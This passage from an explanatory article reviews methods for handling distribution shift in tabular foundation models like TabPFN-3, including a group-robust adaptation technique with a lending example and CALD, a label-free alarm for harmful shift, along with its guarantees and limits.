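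A second test, in November 2026, went worse. *When to Trust a PFN* ran the drift-trained network on 14 datasets. OOD accuracy changed by −1.4 points on average, and by −2.2 points on the datasets where shift did real harm, and every harmful shift stayed harmful. But half of these datasets are images or text that another network had turned into columns of numbers. Shifts such as the change from photographs to drawings do not happen gradually over time, so the test is partly outside what the method was built for. The result is still a useful warning, since a lender seldom knows in advance whether the next shift will be gradual.

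### Adapting a pretrained network to neglected groups

A second remedy keeps the prior unchanged and adapts the trained network to the lender's table. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) addresses changes in the proportions of groups, some of which may be rare in the training data.

Their method relies on how TabPFN-3 makes its final prediction. The network gives every context row a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The estimated probability of default is the total weight on loans that defaulted. Kim and colleagues found that test rows from rare groups put too little weight on context rows from their own group. In a simulation with two groups that each made up 45% of the data and two that each made up 5%, the typical test row from a large group put 97% of its weight on its own group, compared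 with 23% for a small group.

They then use group DRO to train only a small component that rescales each query before the network computes the weights. It has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. Because real tables often lack group labels, they create groups by clustering the rows within each class according to the network's internal representation. After training, the weight on a row's own group was 56% for small groups and 64% for large ones.

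A loan example shows the trade-off. Suppose 10% of salaried borrowers default and 40% of the self-employed, who are rare, and take the simulated weights as they stand, spread evenly within each group:

| | Weight on own group | Estimated default rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, before | 23% | 17% | 40% |
| Self-employed, after | 56% | 27% | 40% |
| Salaried, before | 97% | 11% | 10% |
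| Salaried, after | 64% | 21% | 10% |

The self-employed get a better estimate and the salaried get a worse one.

On five standard tabular datasets, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.94% to 72.57%, and average accuracy over groups rose from 73.75% to 79.31%. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same component without the robust loss, worst-group accuracy was 47.34%, so the robust loss accounts for the gain. The 2022 study of trees and robust networks did not include this comparison.

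It is unclear how much of this gain is robustness in the everyday sense. Kim and colleagues define each group by a personal attribute combined with the label, for example women with high incomes. If 16% of some kind of borrower default, a model that always picks the more likely outcome predicts that all of them will repay, so its accuracy on the defaulters is 0%. Predicting default more readily raises accuracy on the defaulters but lowers it on the repayers. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from moving the threshold to favour the rarer outcome, which a lender might be able to do without retraining the model.

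Results on newer census income data were more modest. Within three states, the average worst-group accuracy rose from 66.80% to 71.06%, while the average over groups fell from 79.64% to 79.21%. In transfers from one state to another, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.17% to 68.32%, and a variant that builds its sources from subsets of the training rows reached 71.89%. In Massachusetts, worst-group accuracy started well above that of the other two states, at 77.02%, but fell to 70.93%. When Kim and colleagues trained on Massachusetts and tested on Michigan, it fell from 71.86% to 66.43%. The method seems to help when some group has low accuracy and to reduce accuracy when none does.

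It is cheap to try. Adaptation took 23.8 seconds per result on average, compared with 214.1 for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network.

### An alarm that needs no labels

*When to Trust a PFN* instead proposes a method, CALD, that leaves the predictions unchanged and warns when they have probably become unreliable. CALD uses a small labelled set from the old population, called the anchor, and a batch of unlabelled new rows.

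1. Record the network's predictions for the new batch.
2. Briefly retrain the last part of the network with two aims: to stay right on the anchor, and to contradict its own recorded predictions on the batch.
3. Measure the loss on the anchor afterwards.
4. Compare it with the losses from the same exercise on batches known to come from the old population. If it is lower than 95% of them, raise the alarm.

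A low loss triggers the alarm because the two aims conflict when the new applicants resemble the old ones. In that case, changing the network's predictions for the new applicants also worsens its predictions on the anchor, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new applicants are very different, the network's predictions for them can change without affecting those on the anchor.

When the data have not shifted, the false-alarm rate is provably at most α + 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of trial batches and α is the share used to set the threshold. The experiments used K = 50 and α = 5%, which gives a limit of about 7%. This limit holds only if the user fixes the settings beforehand. In the main experiments, the researchers chose the learning rate partly using data they knew had shifted, so the limit doesn't cover those results, although a fixed learning rate gave similar detection on average.

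The theorem on detection is weaker. It bounds the difference between the expected anchor losses on old and new batches:

E[loss, old] − E[loss, new] ≥ Tη(γ − εB) − O(T²η²)

Here T is the number of retraining steps, η is their size, γ is how strongly the two aims conflict on familiar rows, ε is how much conflict remains on unfamiliar ones, and B combines some constants. The bound guarantees a difference only if ε is below γ/B, which requires an extreme shift. The researchers estimated these quantities on ten datasets, and none met the condition. They then measured the conflict directly and found it stronger on familiar rows in nine of the ten, so the mechanism seems real even though the theorem's condition fails on these datasets.

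Seven of the 14 test datasets are ordinary tables. The researchers counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points. The last two columns show how often CALD was right, meaning that it raised an alarm only when the shift was harmful.

| Table | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answer | TabPFN | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | +9.4 | Silence | 100% | 100% |
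| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | Silence | 8% | 0% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | Silence | 0% | 76% |
| Census income | −3.1 | Silence | 98% | 42% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | Silence | 2% | 0% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | Alarm | 71% | 71% |
| Forest cover type | −83.5 | Alarm | 100% | 100% |

Only two of the tabular datasets had a harmful shift, and in one of them performance collapsed so badly that almost any monitor would catch it. Most of the evidence that CALD detects harmful shifts comes from the image and text datasets. CALD also raised many false alarms, though the bank result looks worse than it is, because accuracy had dropped by 4.4 points and a bank might well want to know that.

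*When to Trust a PFN* proves that no monitor of this kind can be perfect. The harm depends on how many new rows fall where the model makes mistakes, but the alarm responds to unfamiliar rows anywhere. If the lender attracts many more salaried applicants, whom the model already predicts well, the model's accuracy rises but the alarm may still sound. Under concept shift, accuracy can fall without setting off the alarm. The monitor CALD barely reacted on nine of ten datasets when the researchers swapped the test labels, and they say it cannot detect pure concept shift.

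### Does a shared model remove a reason for neglect?

When boosted trees were the strongest models for tables, each robust method written for neural networks needed a separate version for trees. That is mostly unnecessary now for small and medium tables. Kim and colleagues developed their method on TabPFN-3 and then applied it to four other foundation models, and worst-group accuracy on the five standard tables rose by 19 points on average. CALD works with two models and TabDivER with four. Researchers can now implement a new idea about shift once and try it on the strongest tabular models.

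The obstacle remains for companies with very large tables and for grouped data, where trees and networks trained on each table still led in BeyondArena. Access can also be a barrier, because both the group adaptation and CALD need to change the network's weights. Prior Labs offers its strongest version of TabPFN-3 through an online service or an enterprise licence, and a lender that only sends rows to a service and receives predictions cannot change the weights.

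Pretraining on synthetic tables also gives researchers a new way to work on shift. Changing the generator affects the model's predictions on every later table, whereas researchers have to apply a robust loss to one table at a time. But the generator has to produce the kinds of shift that occur in practice, and the drift-trained network gained far more on synthetic shifts than on real ones. To learn how real tables shift, developers need dated and grouped tables from many sources, which are still the hardest to get.
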